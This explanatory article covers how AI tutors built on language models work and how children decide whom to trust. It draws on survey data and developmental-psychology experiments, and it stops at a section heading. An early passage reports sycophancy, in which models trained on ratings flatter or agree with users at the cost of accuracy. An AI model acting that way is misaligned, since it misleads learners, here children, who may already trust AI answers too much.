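# How AI tutors may shape children's beliefs, values and epistemic independence

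## What is an AI tutor, and what might it change in a child?

An AI tutor is a conversational program that teaches a learner, explains material or gives feedback. Most now run on a large language model, a program that produces text by predicting it one small piece at a time. Some are products that companies build for schools, and others are general chatbots, such as ChatGPT, that children use for homework.

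Children learn most of what they know from other people. Ten-year-olds know that the Earth circles the Sun, or that a war broke out in 1914, because somebody told them. Psychologists call any person or device that tells a child something an *informant*, and they call what the informant says *testimony* when it serves as grounds for belief. An AI tutor is an unusual informant because it answers at any hour, on nearly any subject, in fluent prose, and because a single company's model may answer millions of children. Researchers therefore ask how AI tutors affect children's beliefs, values and ability to judge for themselves, as well as their marks.

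### How a tutor produces an answer

Suppose a ten-year-old types a question: why did the First World War start, and was it fair?

Long before the tutor replies, developers train a language model on an enormous body of text by having it repeatedly predict the next token, meaning a word or part of a word. When a prediction is off, the training procedure slightly adjusts the model's billions of internal numbers. The finished model takes all the text so far and assigns a probability to every possible next token. After "Archduke Franz Ferdinand was", a good model gives "assassinated" a high probability and "elected" almost none. To write an answer, the program picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again, hundreds of times. This procedure has no separate step that sorts facts from opinions. If most of the accounts in the training text blame one country for the war, the model's answers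 will tend to blame it too.

A model fresh from this stage only continues text. Given a child's question, it might carry on with more questions, as a worksheet would. So developers train it further, first on example conversations and then on ratings. People or other models compare alternative answers, and training makes the better-rated kind more likely. This further training gives the tutor its patient, cheerful manner, but it can also introduce faults. Raters sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, and a model that learns from such ratings may agree with or flatter its users even when that makes its answers less accurate, which researchers call sycophancy. The training also reflects the developer's policy on contested questions, which affects whether the tutor answers "was it fair?" with a verdict, a list of views or another question.

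The operator (the company or school that offers the tutor) then adds its own instructions. The program places them before the child's message, usually where the child can't see them. The operator might tell the model to use short sentences, give a hint before any answer, or say nothing about party politics, so the same model can teach quite differently under different instructions. The program may also insert a textbook page or web search results.

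Some tutors also have a memory, meaning that the program keeps notes on a learner between sessions (this learner mixes up dates, likes football, has a grandfather in the army) and adds them to the text from which the model predicts its reply. Personalisation means adapting a tutor's content, difficulty or manner to what it has stored or inferred about one learner, so two classmates can type the same question about 1914 and read different accounts. General assistants and "companion" apps, which companies market as friends, now offer memory and personalisation too, according to *Talking to machines* (Herbert, Lister and colleagues, 2026), a report for eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator.

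If an AI tutor called a war "a tragedy for everybody", a parent would have a hard time finding out why. The phrase might come from the text the tutor was trained on, the developer's ratings of its answers, the school's instructions, or something the child typed last month.

### Purpose-built tutors and general chatbots

Khanmigo, a typical purpose-built AI tutor from the education nonprofit Khan Academy, guides a stuck pupil through a problem step by step. A general chatbot will explain the causes of a war or write the whole essay, depending on what the child asks for. The two kinds of product can use the same underlying model, but they differ in their instructions, teaching material and controls, and these differences matter for learning. Digital Watch's *OECD says generative AI reshapes education with mixed results* summarises an analysis in which tools that draw on learning science produced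 stronger outcomes than general chatbots.

Most teenagers who use AI for schoolwork, however, use general-purpose tools. Common Sense Media, an American nonprofit that studies children's media use, surveyed 1,017 US teenagers aged 13 to 17 in April and May 2026 for its report *Teens in the AI Era* (2026). Seven in ten used AI for schoolwork. Of those, 68% used multi-purpose tools such as ChatGPT or Gemini, and 14% used a purpose-built tutor (they could name several tools). While 77% used AI for help short of a direct answer, such as feedback on a draft, 25% at least sometimes used an answer unchanged. Evidence about a carefully designed tutor is therefore a weak guide to the tools teenagers typically use.

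### Belief, value and epistemic independence

The ten-year-old's message mixes two kinds of question. Asking why the war began concerns the child's beliefs, or what the child takes to be true. Some of these beliefs are easy to check, such as the date of the assassination in Sarajevo, but historians still disagree about others, such as which government deserves most of the blame.

Whether the war was fair depends on the child's values as well as the facts. Historical records can't settle whether a promise to an ally justifies sending conscripts to die. Value influence is a change in what a child thinks good, fair or important that results from contact with an informant. The informant doesn't have to moralize to cause it. A reply that dwells on the invasion of Belgium and leaves out everything the other powers did can steer the child towards a verdict even if each sentence is accurate.

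Epistemic independence is the ability and habit of checking, questioning and revising one's own beliefs, including choosing whom to rely on. Some reliance is unavoidable, since a child can't work out everything about the war that began in 1914 alone. She shows independence by asking how anyone knows, by noticing that her textbook names a different cause, or by asking a grandparent what was fair and then changing her mind for a reason she can give. She might reasonably trust the tutor about the date but not about what was fair. Researchers call this calibrated trust, meaning trust that rises and falls with how reliable the informant is on the question at hand. It is more demanding than selective trust, which is the tendency to believe some informants rather than others because of cues such as past accuracy.

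A child's beliefs can become more accurate while the child becomes less independent, or the reverse. One child may learn the correct cause of a war and become slightly less inclined to check anything. Another may pick up an error but correct it within a week because they usually check what they learn. A history test given before that correction would rank the first child higher, because it doesn't measure the habit of checking.

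Many children seem to lack the background knowledge to judge how far to trust machines. In March 2026, Common Sense Media (2026) also ran a wider census of AI use among 1,204 American children aged 9 to 17. Only 35% rejected the statement that AI can tell true things from false ones. The question is blunt, since current models do get most schoolbook facts right, and a child who ticked "probably true" may have meant only that. But a child who believes AI can tell true from false has little reason to check its answers.

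### Three routes of influence

The most obvious way an AI tutor could influence a child is through what it says, including which causes it mentions or omits in an explanation and what verdict it gives, if any. Herbert and colleagues surveyed 1,950 Australian children aged 10 to 17 in February and March 2026. Among those who had used an AI assistant or companion, 83% had asked it for information or explanations, and 33% had sought advice about what to do in a situation, which is hard to give without taking some view of what matters. Nine per cent reported that a tool had said mean, offensive or unfair things about a group of people. These answers rely on children's recollections and are evidence of what they were exposed to, but not of whether it changed their opinions.

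A tutor can also influence a child through how it speaks. It can make the same point about the alliances of 1914 with "definitely" or with "many historians think", and in a neutral tone or in the first person, as warmly as a friend. In the Australian survey, 62% of users said that the tools had made them feel reassured or proved right at least some of the time, and 45% had felt liked, valued or accepted. Some of this may come from deserved praise, which the figures don't distinguish from flattery, but they do show that many children respond emotionally to these tools.

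The last way a tutor may change a child is by replacing things the child would otherwise do, such as asking a parent, opening a book or staying with a hard question for ten minutes. The extreme form is overdependence, meaning reliance on a tutor that leaves the child less able or less willing to work or judge without it. Survey estimates of how far children have moved in this direction depend on the question. Prothero's *Kids Are Turning to AI Before Adults for Homework Help* (2026) reported that nearly a quarter of American 9- to 17-year-olds would turn to a chatbot for schoolwork help before a trusted adult. But when Common Sense Media asked the 13- to 17-year-olds what they usually do first when stuck, and offered a longer list of options, only 10% chose an AI tool, while a quarter tried to work the problem out and 26% asked a teacher or parent. The second question is probably the better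 measure of how much AI has displaced these activities so far, because it is about actual habits.

Other survey answers are more worrying. Of the teenagers who used AI for schoolwork, 38% agreed that they come up with fewer ideas of their own because AI is available. In the census of 9- to 17-year-olds, 16% of those who used AI for homework had difficulty starting or finishing it without AI, as did 28% of the daily users. Some of this difficulty may have come before the AI use, because children who struggle to stay focused also use AI for schoolwork more often (56% of them at least weekly, against 45% of the rest). OECD's *PISA 2025 Results (Volume I)*, from the international test of 15-year-olds, reports that students who used AI for tasks such as summarising or drafting scored around 20 points lower in science than students who did not use it. Here too, AI use may not be the cause.

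This third route partly determines how much the other two matter. A child who still talks to her teacher and her grandfather about the war will hear rival accounts that she can compare with a slanted answer from the tutor. If she has nobody to ask, she loses less by turning to a machine, but she also has less to check its answers against.

### How many children use AI for learning

In Australia, 78% of the 10- to 17-year-olds in the eSafety survey had used an AI assistant, and 16% of all the children used an assistant or companion at least daily. Among users, 46% said help with schoolwork, study or learning was a reason they used these tools. The sample came from an online panel whose members had volunteered for surveys, so the percentages are approximate even after weighting.

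| Age group | Had ever used an AI assistant, Australia (Herbert and colleagues) | AI users who use it for schoolwork, US (Common Sense Media) | AI users who use it for schoolwork daily, US (Common Sense Media) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9–12 (Australia: 10–12) | 64% | 74% | 12% |
| 13–15 | 86% | 91% | 24% |
| 16–17 | 89% | 94% | 30% |

Of the American 9- to 12-year-olds, 81% had used AI, and roughly six in ten had used it for schoolwork. In both countries, use changes most at about age 13, though it starts well before then. The most popular chatbots officially require users to be at least 13, but Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026) reports that 36% of American 9-year-olds and 55% of 11-year-olds had used a chatbot or companion. The evidence for younger children is thin and relies on what parents say. THE Journal's *Research* (2025), citing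 a census of American children up to age eight, puts the share using AI for learning at one in three.

These numbers depend heavily on what counts as AI. *How Teens Use and View AI*, a Pew Research Center report (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026), found in an autumn 2025 survey that just over half of US teenagers had used chatbots for schoolwork. Common Sense Media's 70% covers AI tools of any kind. Its census, which also counted the AI summaries at the top of search results, implies more than 80% for the same ages. Some of the difference may be growth between the surveys, but a good part of it must come from the definitions.

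Trends are safer to judge within a single survey series. In Britain, Forrest (2026) reported in *What UK Teenagers think in 2026* that 51% of 2,087 teenagers had used AI for homework or coursework, up from 29% in 2023. Ofcom's *Younger phone owners, the rise of AI, and consumption over creation* (2026) reported that 56% of 8- to 17-year-olds used AI in May. A later Ofcom survey found that 81% of those online had used a chatbot within six months, 53% of them for schoolwork, according to Children of the Digital Age's *When Children Turn to AI Chatbots for More Than Homework* (2026). Across 17 European countries, about seven in ten children reported using generative AI, according to LSE's *New report underlines how AI is already a major part of childhood* (2026). Many had not decided to start using it, because the tools appeared inside search engines and messaging apps they already used.

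### What researchers put in front of children

Surveys count users, but researchers have to watch children using a machine to find out how it affects their judgement. The machine researchers choose limits what they can conclude. *Growing up with Artificial Intelligence* (Xu and He, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of machine.

Studies of commercial products, such as the Alexa voice assistant, ChatGPT or Khanmigo, show how children interact with tools they really use. In a 2019 study, Lovato and colleagues recorded five- and six-year-olds talking to Google Assistant. The children mostly asked for facts, but also asked about the assistant's age and favourite colour. Outsiders can't change a single feature of a commercial product, so it is hard to say which feature produced an effect. Products also change over time. Voice assistants in 2019 gave short, rigid replies, so we can only infer that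 results from them apply to current tutors. For Lovato and colleagues' results, that inference has some support from a 2025 study by Oh and colleagues, described by Xu and He, which found a similar mix of questions when eight- to ten-year-olds used a generative chatbot.

Research prototypes are less realistic but give researchers more control. A team can build two versions of a tutor that differ only in whether they ask a guiding question before answering, randomly assign children to them, and attribute any difference in results to the question. But researchers design these systems to teach well, often following a particular theory of learning, so the results are closer to a best case than to what a child would typically get from a general chatbot at home.

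The remaining kind of study may involve no AI at all. In what researchers call the Wizard of Oz method, a hidden person operates the robot or speaker while the child believes that it works by itself. The operator follows a script, so every child hears the same words and, if the study calls for it, the same mistake at the same moment. This is a very good way to learn how children respond to a given behaviour, but not how often a real tutor behaves that way. A five-year-old who stops believing a scripted robot after it misnames two familiar objects shows that she can lose trust in a machine because of its errors, but we can't infer from this whether a ten-year-old would catch one wrong claim about 1914 in a page of fluent and mostly correct prose.

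## How do children decide which people to believe?

Many experiments on children's trust in robots and voice assistants borrow a design that psychologists first used with human speakers. It tests whether a child will believe one person over another after seeing how often each has been right. Most of the children in these studies were three to six years old and were learning made-up words, so any conclusion about a ten-year-old with an AI tutor is an inference.

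### The two-speaker experiment

Koenig and Harris (2005), in *Preschoolers mistrust ignorant and inaccurate speakers*, tested 119 three- and four-year-olds with the now-standard version of this experiment. Pasquini, Corriveau and colleagues (2007) later ran a close copy of it in *Preschoolers Monitor the Relative Accuracy of Informants*.

The child watches short films with an experimenter. In one, a man puts a brush between two women in different-coloured shirts and asks each what it is. One says it's a brush and the other says it's a plate. The experimenter pauses the film, repeats both answers and asks the child what she thinks it is. Almost all children answer correctly, so they know enough to judge the two speakers. After four familiar objects, the experimenter asks which woman was not very good at answering.

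Next the man brings out an object that the child can't name, such as a sprinkler attachment. The experimenter asks which woman the child would like to ask about it (the "ask" question). One woman then calls it a "dax", the other calls it a "wug", and the experimenter asks the child which name is right (the "endorse" question). Both words are nonsense, so the child can only judge by what she remembers about the women. If she ignores their records, she will pick the accurate woman about half the time.

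The four-year-olds in Koenig and Harris's study did better than that on both questions, but the three-year-olds did not. Pasquini and colleagues suspected that the younger children had trouble keeping track of which woman was which. The researchers left each woman in the same seat, referred to her by the colour of her shirt and showed four familiar objects instead of three. Three-year-olds then endorsed the accurate woman's word 67% of the time, and four-year-olds 88%. So the demands of the task probably caused at least part of the three-year-olds' earlier failure.

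Corriveau and Harris (2009) found that three- and four-year-olds still favoured the more accurate speaker up to a week later. Pasquini and colleagues take this as a sign that children don't treat the wrong names as a joke, since they would be unlikely to hold a joke against someone a week later.

Researchers disagree about how early selective trust begins. *How Children Learn from Others* (Sobel and Finiasz, 2020) reviewed 63 papers covering 6,525 participants and concluded that even the youngest groups seemed to learn words selectively. But *The cognitive underpinnings and early development of children's selective trust* (Schmid, Bleijlevens and colleagues, 2024) found no sign of selective trust in two-year-olds, even in a test that tracked their gaze and required no answer. Many earlier toddler studies gave each child only one speaker, either accurate or inaccurate. Schmid and colleagues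 point out that a toddler may learn less from a woman who calls an apple a dog simply because the situation is bizarre, without forming any view of her.

### How children respond to error rates

Outside the laboratory, few people are always right or always wrong. Pasquini and colleagues therefore varied how many familiar objects each woman named correctly, in two experiments with about 20 to 30 children in each age group. The table shows the share of "endorse" answers that went to the more accurate woman, where 50% is chance.

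| Correct names out of four (better speaker, worse speaker) | Three-year-olds | Four-year-olds |
|---|---|---|
| 4 and 0 | 67% | 88% |
| 4 and 1 | 68% | 80% |
| 3 and 0, first experiment | 50% | 80% |
| 3 and 0, second experiment | 55% | 69% |
| 3 and 1 | 51% | 62% |

Three-year-olds favoured the better speaker only when she had a perfect record. Pasquini and colleagues infer that children of this age trust everybody at first and stop trusting anyone who makes a single error. When the experimenter asked which of two imperfect speakers was bad at answering, some children objected that neither was very good. However, this rule doesn't explain why, when one woman had been right three times and the other once, three-year-olds could say which was better more often than chance. Even then, they showed no preference for the better woman's word.

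Four-year-olds seem to keep a rough count of errors. Their preference for the more accurate person weakened when the two people's records were closer together. When one person had been right three times and the other once, the children did no better than chance in choosing whom to ask.

Pasquini and colleagues could not tell whether four-year-olds track the number of errors or the proportion. They propose comparing a speaker who is wrong four times out of eight with one who is wrong four times out of four. A child who only counts errors would see no difference between them. The distinction would matter a good deal with an AI tutor. Suppose a tutor answers a thousand questions and gets ten wrong, while a teacher answers fifty and gets five wrong. A child who counts errors would trust the teacher more, even though the tutor is right 99% of the time and the teacher 90%. Pasquini and colleagues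 suggest that older children may well judge by proportion, but this is a guess, since they did not test that age group.

### Accuracy against familiarity

Children also prefer some speakers for reasons that have little to do with accuracy, such as familiarity, a local accent or a confident manner. In *Choosing your informant*, Corriveau and Harris (2009) tested how familiarity and accuracy affected the trust of 61 children aged three, four and five. Each child heard a familiar teacher and an unfamiliar one give different names for new objects, and at first all three age groups preferred the familiar teacher. The children then watched one of the two teachers misname ordinary objects. This barely changed the three-year-olds' preferences, even when their own teacher had been wrong, but the older children's trust shifted with accuracy. Corriveau, Kinzler and Harris (2013) similarly proposed,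 based on work on accents, that children rely increasingly on past reliability during the preschool years.

*The role of epistemic and social characteristics in children's selective trust* (Tong, Wang and Danovitch, 2020) statistically pooled the results of 51 studies of three- to six-year-olds in three meta-analyses. Children showed a medium-to-large preference for the more knowledgeable speaker in the first analysis, and for the speaker with more appealing social characteristics in the second. The third covered experiments in which the more knowledgeable speaker had less appealing social characteristics. Four- to six-year-olds consistently trusted the more knowledgeable speaker, but three-year-olds did not reliably do so.

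Children's preference for accurate speakers can disappear when the less accurate person is more appealing. *Children's Selective Trust*, an earlier review by Tong, Wang and Li (2019), reports this preference as an effect size in standard deviations, where zero means no preference. The median for endorsing the accurate speaker was 0.61 at age three and 0.96 at age four. When social characteristics competed with accuracy, the median fell to −0.17, a slight preference for the less accurate speaker. The 2020 analysis is still a better guide to development because it separates the age groups.

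In all these experiments, the children could see who was wrong. When they can't, they may trust a speaker just for being informative. In *The Quantity-Competence Presumption*, one character spoke only in tautologies, which had to be true but taught the child nothing, while the other made informative claims that the child couldn't check. By age five, children consistently preferred to learn from the informative character, and four-year-olds did so on some measures. A chatbot that always has a full answer may gain trust in the same way, although the experiment did not test chatbots.

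### Believing a lone speaker

The two-speaker experiment makes young children look like fairly careful judges. They look much less careful when only one person is talking to them.

In *Young Children Have a Specific, Highly Robust Bias to Trust Testimony*, Jaswal and colleagues (2010) hid a sticker in one of two places. An adult told some three-year-olds that it was in the other place. With others, she put an arrow on the wrong place without saying that the sticker was there. At first, all the children searched in the wrong place. Those who saw the arrow soon learned to look in the opposite place, but those who heard the false statement kept being fooled. Jaswal and colleagues conclude that three-year-olds have a specific tendency to believe what people tell them, beyond a general trust in people.

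This result has another possible explanation. *The pragmatic role of trust in young children's interpretation of unfamiliar signals* argues that a child misled by a signal can either stop trusting the person who gave it or keep trusting her and reconsider what the signal means. An arrow might mean "not here", but the words "it's in this one" are much harder to reinterpret, so the children who saw the arrow may have trusted the adult just as much as those who heard her speak. On either reading, though, three-year-olds kept acting on false statements after repeated evidence that they were false.

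Believing what people say by default usually helps children, because a child who waited for proof would learn very little. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Young Children Are Especially Trusting of Things They're Told*, Jaswal gives the example of a child accepting that an eel is a fish even though it looks like a snake. Children may also find this default hard to override. *Can't stop believing* (2014) reports that children who believed a speaker over their own eyes also had more difficulty holding back a habitual response in other tasks. This correlation doesn't establish that weak self-control causes the belief.

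*In the absence of conflicting testimony young children trust inaccurate informants* offers the closest human parallel to a child with a single tutor. In its three experiments, 182 three- and four-year-olds first learned that a speaker had been wrong about familiar objects. When that speaker later named a new object and nobody contradicted her, the children systematically accepted the name. If a second, neutral speaker offered a different name, they preferred the neutral speaker's. But if the neutral speaker was present and said nothing, they accepted the unreliable speaker's name instead of asking. By analogy, a parent who sits silently in the room may do little to stop a child from believing a tutor's mistake.

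Older children can be warier of a lone adult. In *The impact of information accuracy on the selective trust of children*, Mou, Mu and colleagues (2025) sent a woman the children didn't know into a kindergarten room. She named each child's parents, correctly or incorrectly, and invited the child to come out to her car for a gift. Among three- and four-year-olds, 69% left with her when the names were right and 57% when they were wrong, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Among five- and six-year-olds, 47% left when the names were right, but only one child did when they were wrong. Each condition had only about 15 children. The wrong names also gave the children a particular reason for suspicion, since a family friend would know their parents' names, and many of the children had learned not to go with strangers. They would not have these reasons to doubt someone who got a date wrong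 in a history answer.

### A Bayesian account

Shafto, Eaves and colleagues (2012), in *Epistemic trust*, offer a mathematical account of how a child might decide whom to believe. It is Bayesian, meaning that the child starts with some expectations (her prior) and revises them according to how well each possibility explains what she hears. She has three things to work out together: the correct name of the object (*s*), whether the speaker knows it (*k*), and whether the speaker means to help (*h*). By Bayes' rule,

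P(*s*, *k*, *h* | name heard) ∝ P(name heard | *s*, *k*, *h*) × P(*s*) × P(*k*) × P(*h*).

The first term on the right is the chance that a speaker of a given kind would say that name. In the model, a knowledgeable speaker always believes the correct name, while an ignorant one believes a name at random. A helpful speaker will probably say the name they believe, and an unhelpful one will probably say something else. If the child already knows that the object is a brush, *s* is fixed, and a speaker who calls it a "plate" falls in her opinion. If the object is new, she uses her opinion of the speaker to judge the name.

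The model includes intent because an informant's knowledge can't explain all the results. In an experiment by Mascaro and Sperber (2009), which Shafto and colleagues use to test the model, a puppet looked under two cups, one of which hid a sweet, and then pointed to a cup. Before any warning, four-year-olds always followed the puppet. After an experimenter told them that it always lied, they chose the other cup about 77% of the time. The puppet had seen the sweet, so the children must have distrusted its intentions. Three-year-olds followed the puppet even after the warning.

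Shafto and colleagues explain the age difference by a change in children's prior expectations of how helpful people are. On a scale from 0 to 1, four-year-olds' choices fit best with an expected helpfulness of 0.6 and three-year-olds' with 0.9, which the model also treats as a firmer belief. In the model, directly observing one clearly unhelpful act would lower a four-year-old's expectation to 0.3 but a three-year-old's only to about 0.68. Across four sets of experiments with four-year-olds, the model's predictions correlated with the children's choices at 0.82. That is a good fit, but Shafto and colleagues chose the prior expectations partly to match the data. They also acknowledge that three-year-olds may not have understood the word "liar".

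A simpler version shows how the updating works. It combines knowledge and intent into one number, the speaker's accuracy, and describes the child's belief about that number with a Beta distribution. Beta(*a*, *b*) works like a tally of *a* right answers and *b* wrong ones, and the expected accuracy is *a* / (*a* + *b*). Suppose the child starts with mild optimism:

- Before the speaker has said anything, the belief is Beta(2, 1), with an expected accuracy of 2/3, or 0.67.
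- After four correct answers, it is Beta(6, 1), with an expected accuracy of 6/7, or 0.86.
- After one later error, it is Beta(6, 2), with an expected accuracy of 6/8, or 0.75.

The speaker loses some trust after the error, but she still has more than she started with. By the same arithmetic, Pasquini and colleagues' speakers, who gave four, three, one or no correct names out of four, have expected accuracies of 0.86, 0.71, 0.43 and 0.29. The gap is widest (0.57) between the speakers with four and no correct names, and narrowest (0.29) between those with three and one, where four-year-olds' preferences were also weakest. The arithmetic fits three-year-olds less well. The gap is 0.43 both for four against one and for three against none, yet they preferred the better speaker only in the first case. The rule of distrusting anyone who makes an error describes them better.

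The arithmetic also suggests that a long record of correct answers could preserve a child's trust in a tutor after a mistake. After a hundred correct answers, the child's expected accuracy for the tutor is 0.99, and one error lowers it only to 0.98. This is sensible if the next question resembles the previous hundred, but a single accuracy score doesn't let the child calibrate trust by topic, such as by trusting a tutor on dates but not on whether a war was fair. The simple version also weights old and new answers equally, although an informant's reliability is likely to change over time, as Ronfard and Lane (2016) point out.

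Shafto and colleagues say their model describes the problem children solve, and make no claim about how the brain solves it. Other experiments have found clear departures from ideal Bayesian reasoning. Gelpí, Otsubo and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Sensitivity to Shared Information and Personal Experience*, asked 492 four- and five-year-olds to work out which of two jars some toys had come from. Several people agreed on one jar. Sometimes each had seen a different toy, and sometimes they had all seen the same one, which should make their agreement less convincing. The children trusted the majority equally in both cases. They also gave too much weight to a toy they had seen themselves. When they judged similar evidence without any testimony, their choices matched the model, so the difficulty seems to lie in reasoning about what other people have seen.

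Shared sources could matter with AI tutors too. If three classmates have all asked the same chatbot, their agreement is little better evidence than one answer, but a five-year-old might count it as three. Older children may do better. In a study by Einav that Gelpí and colleagues describe, eight- and nine-year-olds preferred a group whose members had reached the same answer independently to a group whose members had looked at each other's answers. Five-year-olds preferred the group that had looked at each other's answers.

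### A general good or bad impression

Young children may form a general impression of a person as good or bad and apply it to everything that person does, rather than estimating the person's knowledge and intent. Hermes, Behne and Rakoczy (2018) support this account with evidence that young children expect nice people to be knowledgeable and knowledgeable people to be nice. If this were the whole explanation, children who found a tutor good at spelling would also trust it more on every other subject, including what is fair.

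Hermes and colleagues also describe evidence against the idea that children rely on a general impression of a person. In this research, children met one person who was good at naming toys and another who was good at fixing them. From age three, they went to the first for names and the second for repairs, although a general impression would have led them to rate the two about equally. The meta-analyses by Tong, Wang and Danovitch also found that an appealing manner no longer made up for ignorance from age four. At age three it often did, so the youngest children may rely on a general impression.

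*Retrospective inferences in selective trust* (Schütte, Mani and Behne, 2020) reversed the usual order of events. Forty-two five-year-olds first heard two women disagree about which of two toys was the "Mido", then saw one of the women misname ordinary objects. When the experimenter asked for the Mido, 69% chose the toy that the reliable woman had pointed to. Children can't have done this simply by paying more attention to the accurate speaker, because they heard both claims before they knew who was accurate. Their choices alone don't show whether they judged the women's knowledge of names or just formed a bad general impression of the one who made mistakes. But 16 of the 29 children who chose the reliable woman's toy explained their choice by how well the women had named things, which is a judgement about a specific skill.

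Group averages can hide how inconsistently individual children apply such judgements. *Savvy or haphazard?* gave 176 children aged three to six several kinds of selective-learning tasks and found that a child's performance on one was mostly unrelated to their performance on another. Either children use different strategies for different cues, or the tasks measure individuals poorly. Either way, a child who passes one of these tests may not be a good judge of informants in general.

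A general chatbot could make it harder for children to tell one skill from another. The person who named toys and the person who fixed them were doing visibly different jobs, but a chatbot explains fractions and judges a playground quarrel in the same fluent prose. Even a child who can match an informant to a task would have few clues that the two answers deserve different amounts of trust.

### From two speakers to one tutor

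A forced choice measures which of two speakers a child trusts more, but not how much the child trusts either. In the worked example, the speaker with one error still had an expected accuracy of 0.75. A child would always pick a speaker at 0.86 over her, but might accept everything she said if there were nobody else to ask. Chance results are also ambiguous. When three-year-olds showed no preference between two imperfect speakers, they may have distrusted both, as Pasquini and colleagues think, or still trusted both, as the strong prior in Shafto and colleagues' model would suggest.

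The experimenter also makes the child's task easier by supplying a second opinion. A child alone with a tutor has to suspect that something is wrong, decide to look elsewhere and know whom to ask. Blakey, Rafetseder and colleagues (2021), in *Development of strategic social information seeking*, studied whether 218 children aged three to eight knew whom to ask. The children had to choose which of four demonstrators could provide the information they needed to unlock a box. They improved with age, and the seven- and eight-year-olds did especially well. Children seem to learn to find a useful source later than they learn to choose between two that an adult has provided, although unlocking a box is quite different from checking a history answer.

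A four-year-old can trust a speaker less for calling a brush a plate because she already knows what a brush is, but a pupil usually asks a tutor about things she doesn't know. In the Beta calculation, only answers the pupil can check should count towards the tally. If she counts every fluent answer as correct, her trust will rise whether or not the tutor is accurate.

Children in these experiments may also have agreed with claims they didn't believe. In *The Quest for Truth*, some children tested a surprising claim and found that it was false, but 29% or 43% of them still endorsed it, depending on which kind of experimenter had made it. Some may have done so out of politeness, and *Why Children Are Not Always Epistemically Vigilant* argues more generally that children sometimes go along with unreliable speakers for social reasons. A child might feel less need to be polite to a chatbot. Children's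 default of believing a lone speaker may also be weaker with machines. In *Living in a digital ecology*, three- and four-year-olds kept trusting people, but not robots or voice assistants, after they had been wrong.

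## Do children judge machines by the same rules?

Preschoolers may lose trust in a machine sooner than in a person, but many slightly older children would rather ask the machine. In a study published in *Computers in Human Behavior Reports* in September 2026, Kim Astor and colleagues at Uppsala University in Sweden let six- and eight-year-olds choose between ChatGPT and one of their parents. The children chose ChatGPT about two-thirds of the time on questions about facts and about other people's behaviour. Most earlier experiments had compared older devices with adults the child didn't know.

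### ChatGPT or a parent

SmarterArticles' *Mum or the Machine* (2026) describes how Astor and colleagues tested 35 children of each age in 2025. The parent waited in a nearby room and could answer by smartphone. ChatGPT could answer through an iPad in voice mode, and the researchers had told it the child's name and interests. Each child chatted with ChatGPT for about five minutes and saw a short demonstration. The child then heard 21 questions and picked one source to answer each.

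There were seven factual questions, seven social ones and seven about the child's own life. The table gives the average scores on a scale from −7 (always the parent) to +7 (always ChatGPT).

| Kind of question | Example | Six-year-olds | Eight-year-olds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | How far is it to the moon? | +2.23 | +2.09 |
| Social | What does it mean if someone looks at you a lot but says nothing? | +2.74 | +2.83 |
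| Personal | What was the child's first word? | −2.60 | −4.26 |

With seven questions of each kind, a score of +2.23 means children took 66% of the questions of that kind to ChatGPT. By the same conversion, both age groups took about 70% of the social questions to ChatGPT, but six-year-olds took only 31% of the personal questions to it and eight-year-olds took only 20%. One child explained, "The AI knows more about everything, but my mom knows more about me."

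Astor and colleagues had expected the results for factual and personal questions but made no prediction about social ones. The small gap between the social and factual scores could be due to chance, so the children apparently treated a question about a silent stare as something to look up, like the distance to the moon. But a question about a stare has no single checkable answer, because the answer depends on who is staring and what happened at school that day, which a parent may well know. Astor and colleagues suggest that children who often ask AI about people might also absorb its way of describing thoughts and feelings, though their experiment didn't test this.

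Most of the children (82%), and nearly all of the eight-year-olds (94%), said that ChatGPT could make mistakes. Yet 51% of all the children thought the AI knew the most, 26% thought it knew as much as their parent, and 23%, including only one eight-year-old, thought their parent knew more. Astor and colleagues call it a "developmental paradox" that the older children were more aware of the AI's errors but rated it higher relative to their parents.

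This is less of a paradox if the children think parents make mistakes too. "Everyone can make mistakes," one six-year-old said. It makes sense to ask a fallible source if the alternative seems more fallible. Calibrated trust is harder, because it requires distinctions such as suspecting that ChatGPT is more likely to be wrong about a classmate's mood than about the moon. The children's choices show little sign that they made such distinctions.

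Some of the children's enthusiasm may have come from the set-up. They had more time to warm up with ChatGPT than with their parent, and talking to it may have been a novelty. All the children came from one university city, and the researchers didn't ask them to explain their choices. The researchers also tested the two age groups at different times, which makes the comparison between ages less reliable.

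### Machines that have been wrong

The children in Uppsala had no record of right and wrong answers to judge from. Several other experiments gave preschoolers such a record, using versions of the word-learning test that psychologists had developed for human speakers.

Li and Yow (2024), in *Younger, not older, children trust an inaccurate human informant more*, tested 120 Singaporean children aged three to five in 2017 and 2018. Each child met one informant, either a woman or a humanoid robot called NAO. The informant named familiar objects, such as a ball or a book, correctly for some children and incorrectly for others. The researchers then checked whether the child accepted that informant's names for new objects. According to Asia Research News' *Robots versus humans*, the woman copied the robot's movements to keep the conditions comparable. A separate experimenter asked the questions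 so that children would feel less pressure to agree with the informant.

In Li and Yow's study, children of all ages trusted the accurate robot about as much as the accurate woman. The researchers divided the children into two groups at about four years and seven months. The older group distrusted the inaccurate robot and the inaccurate woman about equally, while the younger group distrusted the robot more.

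In *Living in a digital ecology* (2025), Geng, Zeng and Huang ran a similar test with 180 Chinese preschoolers and added a voice assistant. They randomly assigned each child to an accurate or inaccurate voice assistant, robot or person. As in Li and Yow's younger group, the children were more forgiving of people than of machines. They showed no sign of the older group's even-handedness, probably because of their age. They were just over four on average, so most would have fallen into the younger group.

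Children this age judge machines more strictly by their track record than they do people. Li and Yow think younger children pay more attention to who the informant is, and older children to what the informant knows. But a child could apply the same rule to machines and people and still treat them differently.

Suppose a child expects both a woman and a robot to be right 80% of the time, but has met many more people than robots. In the Beta calculation from the two-speaker experiments, the child's starting belief might be Beta(16, 4) for the woman and Beta(4, 1) for the robot. These values are invented for illustration.

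| What the child has seen | Expected accuracy, woman | Expected accuracy, robot |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 16/20 = 0.80 | 4/5 = 0.80 |
| Four correct names | 20/24 = 0.83 | 8/9 = 0.89 |
| Four wrong names | 16/24 = 0.67 | 4/9 = 0.44 |

A child trusts the robot and the person about equally after four correct names, but trusts the robot much less after four wrong ones, perhaps because she had less earlier experience of robots to set against the errors. If so, children who grow up talking to machines every day will be less put off by a machine's mistakes. Or young children may think that a faulty machine will stay faulty, whereas a person can do better next time. More experience wouldn't necessarily change that belief. Neither experiment shows which explanation is right.

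### An accurate machine against an inaccurate person

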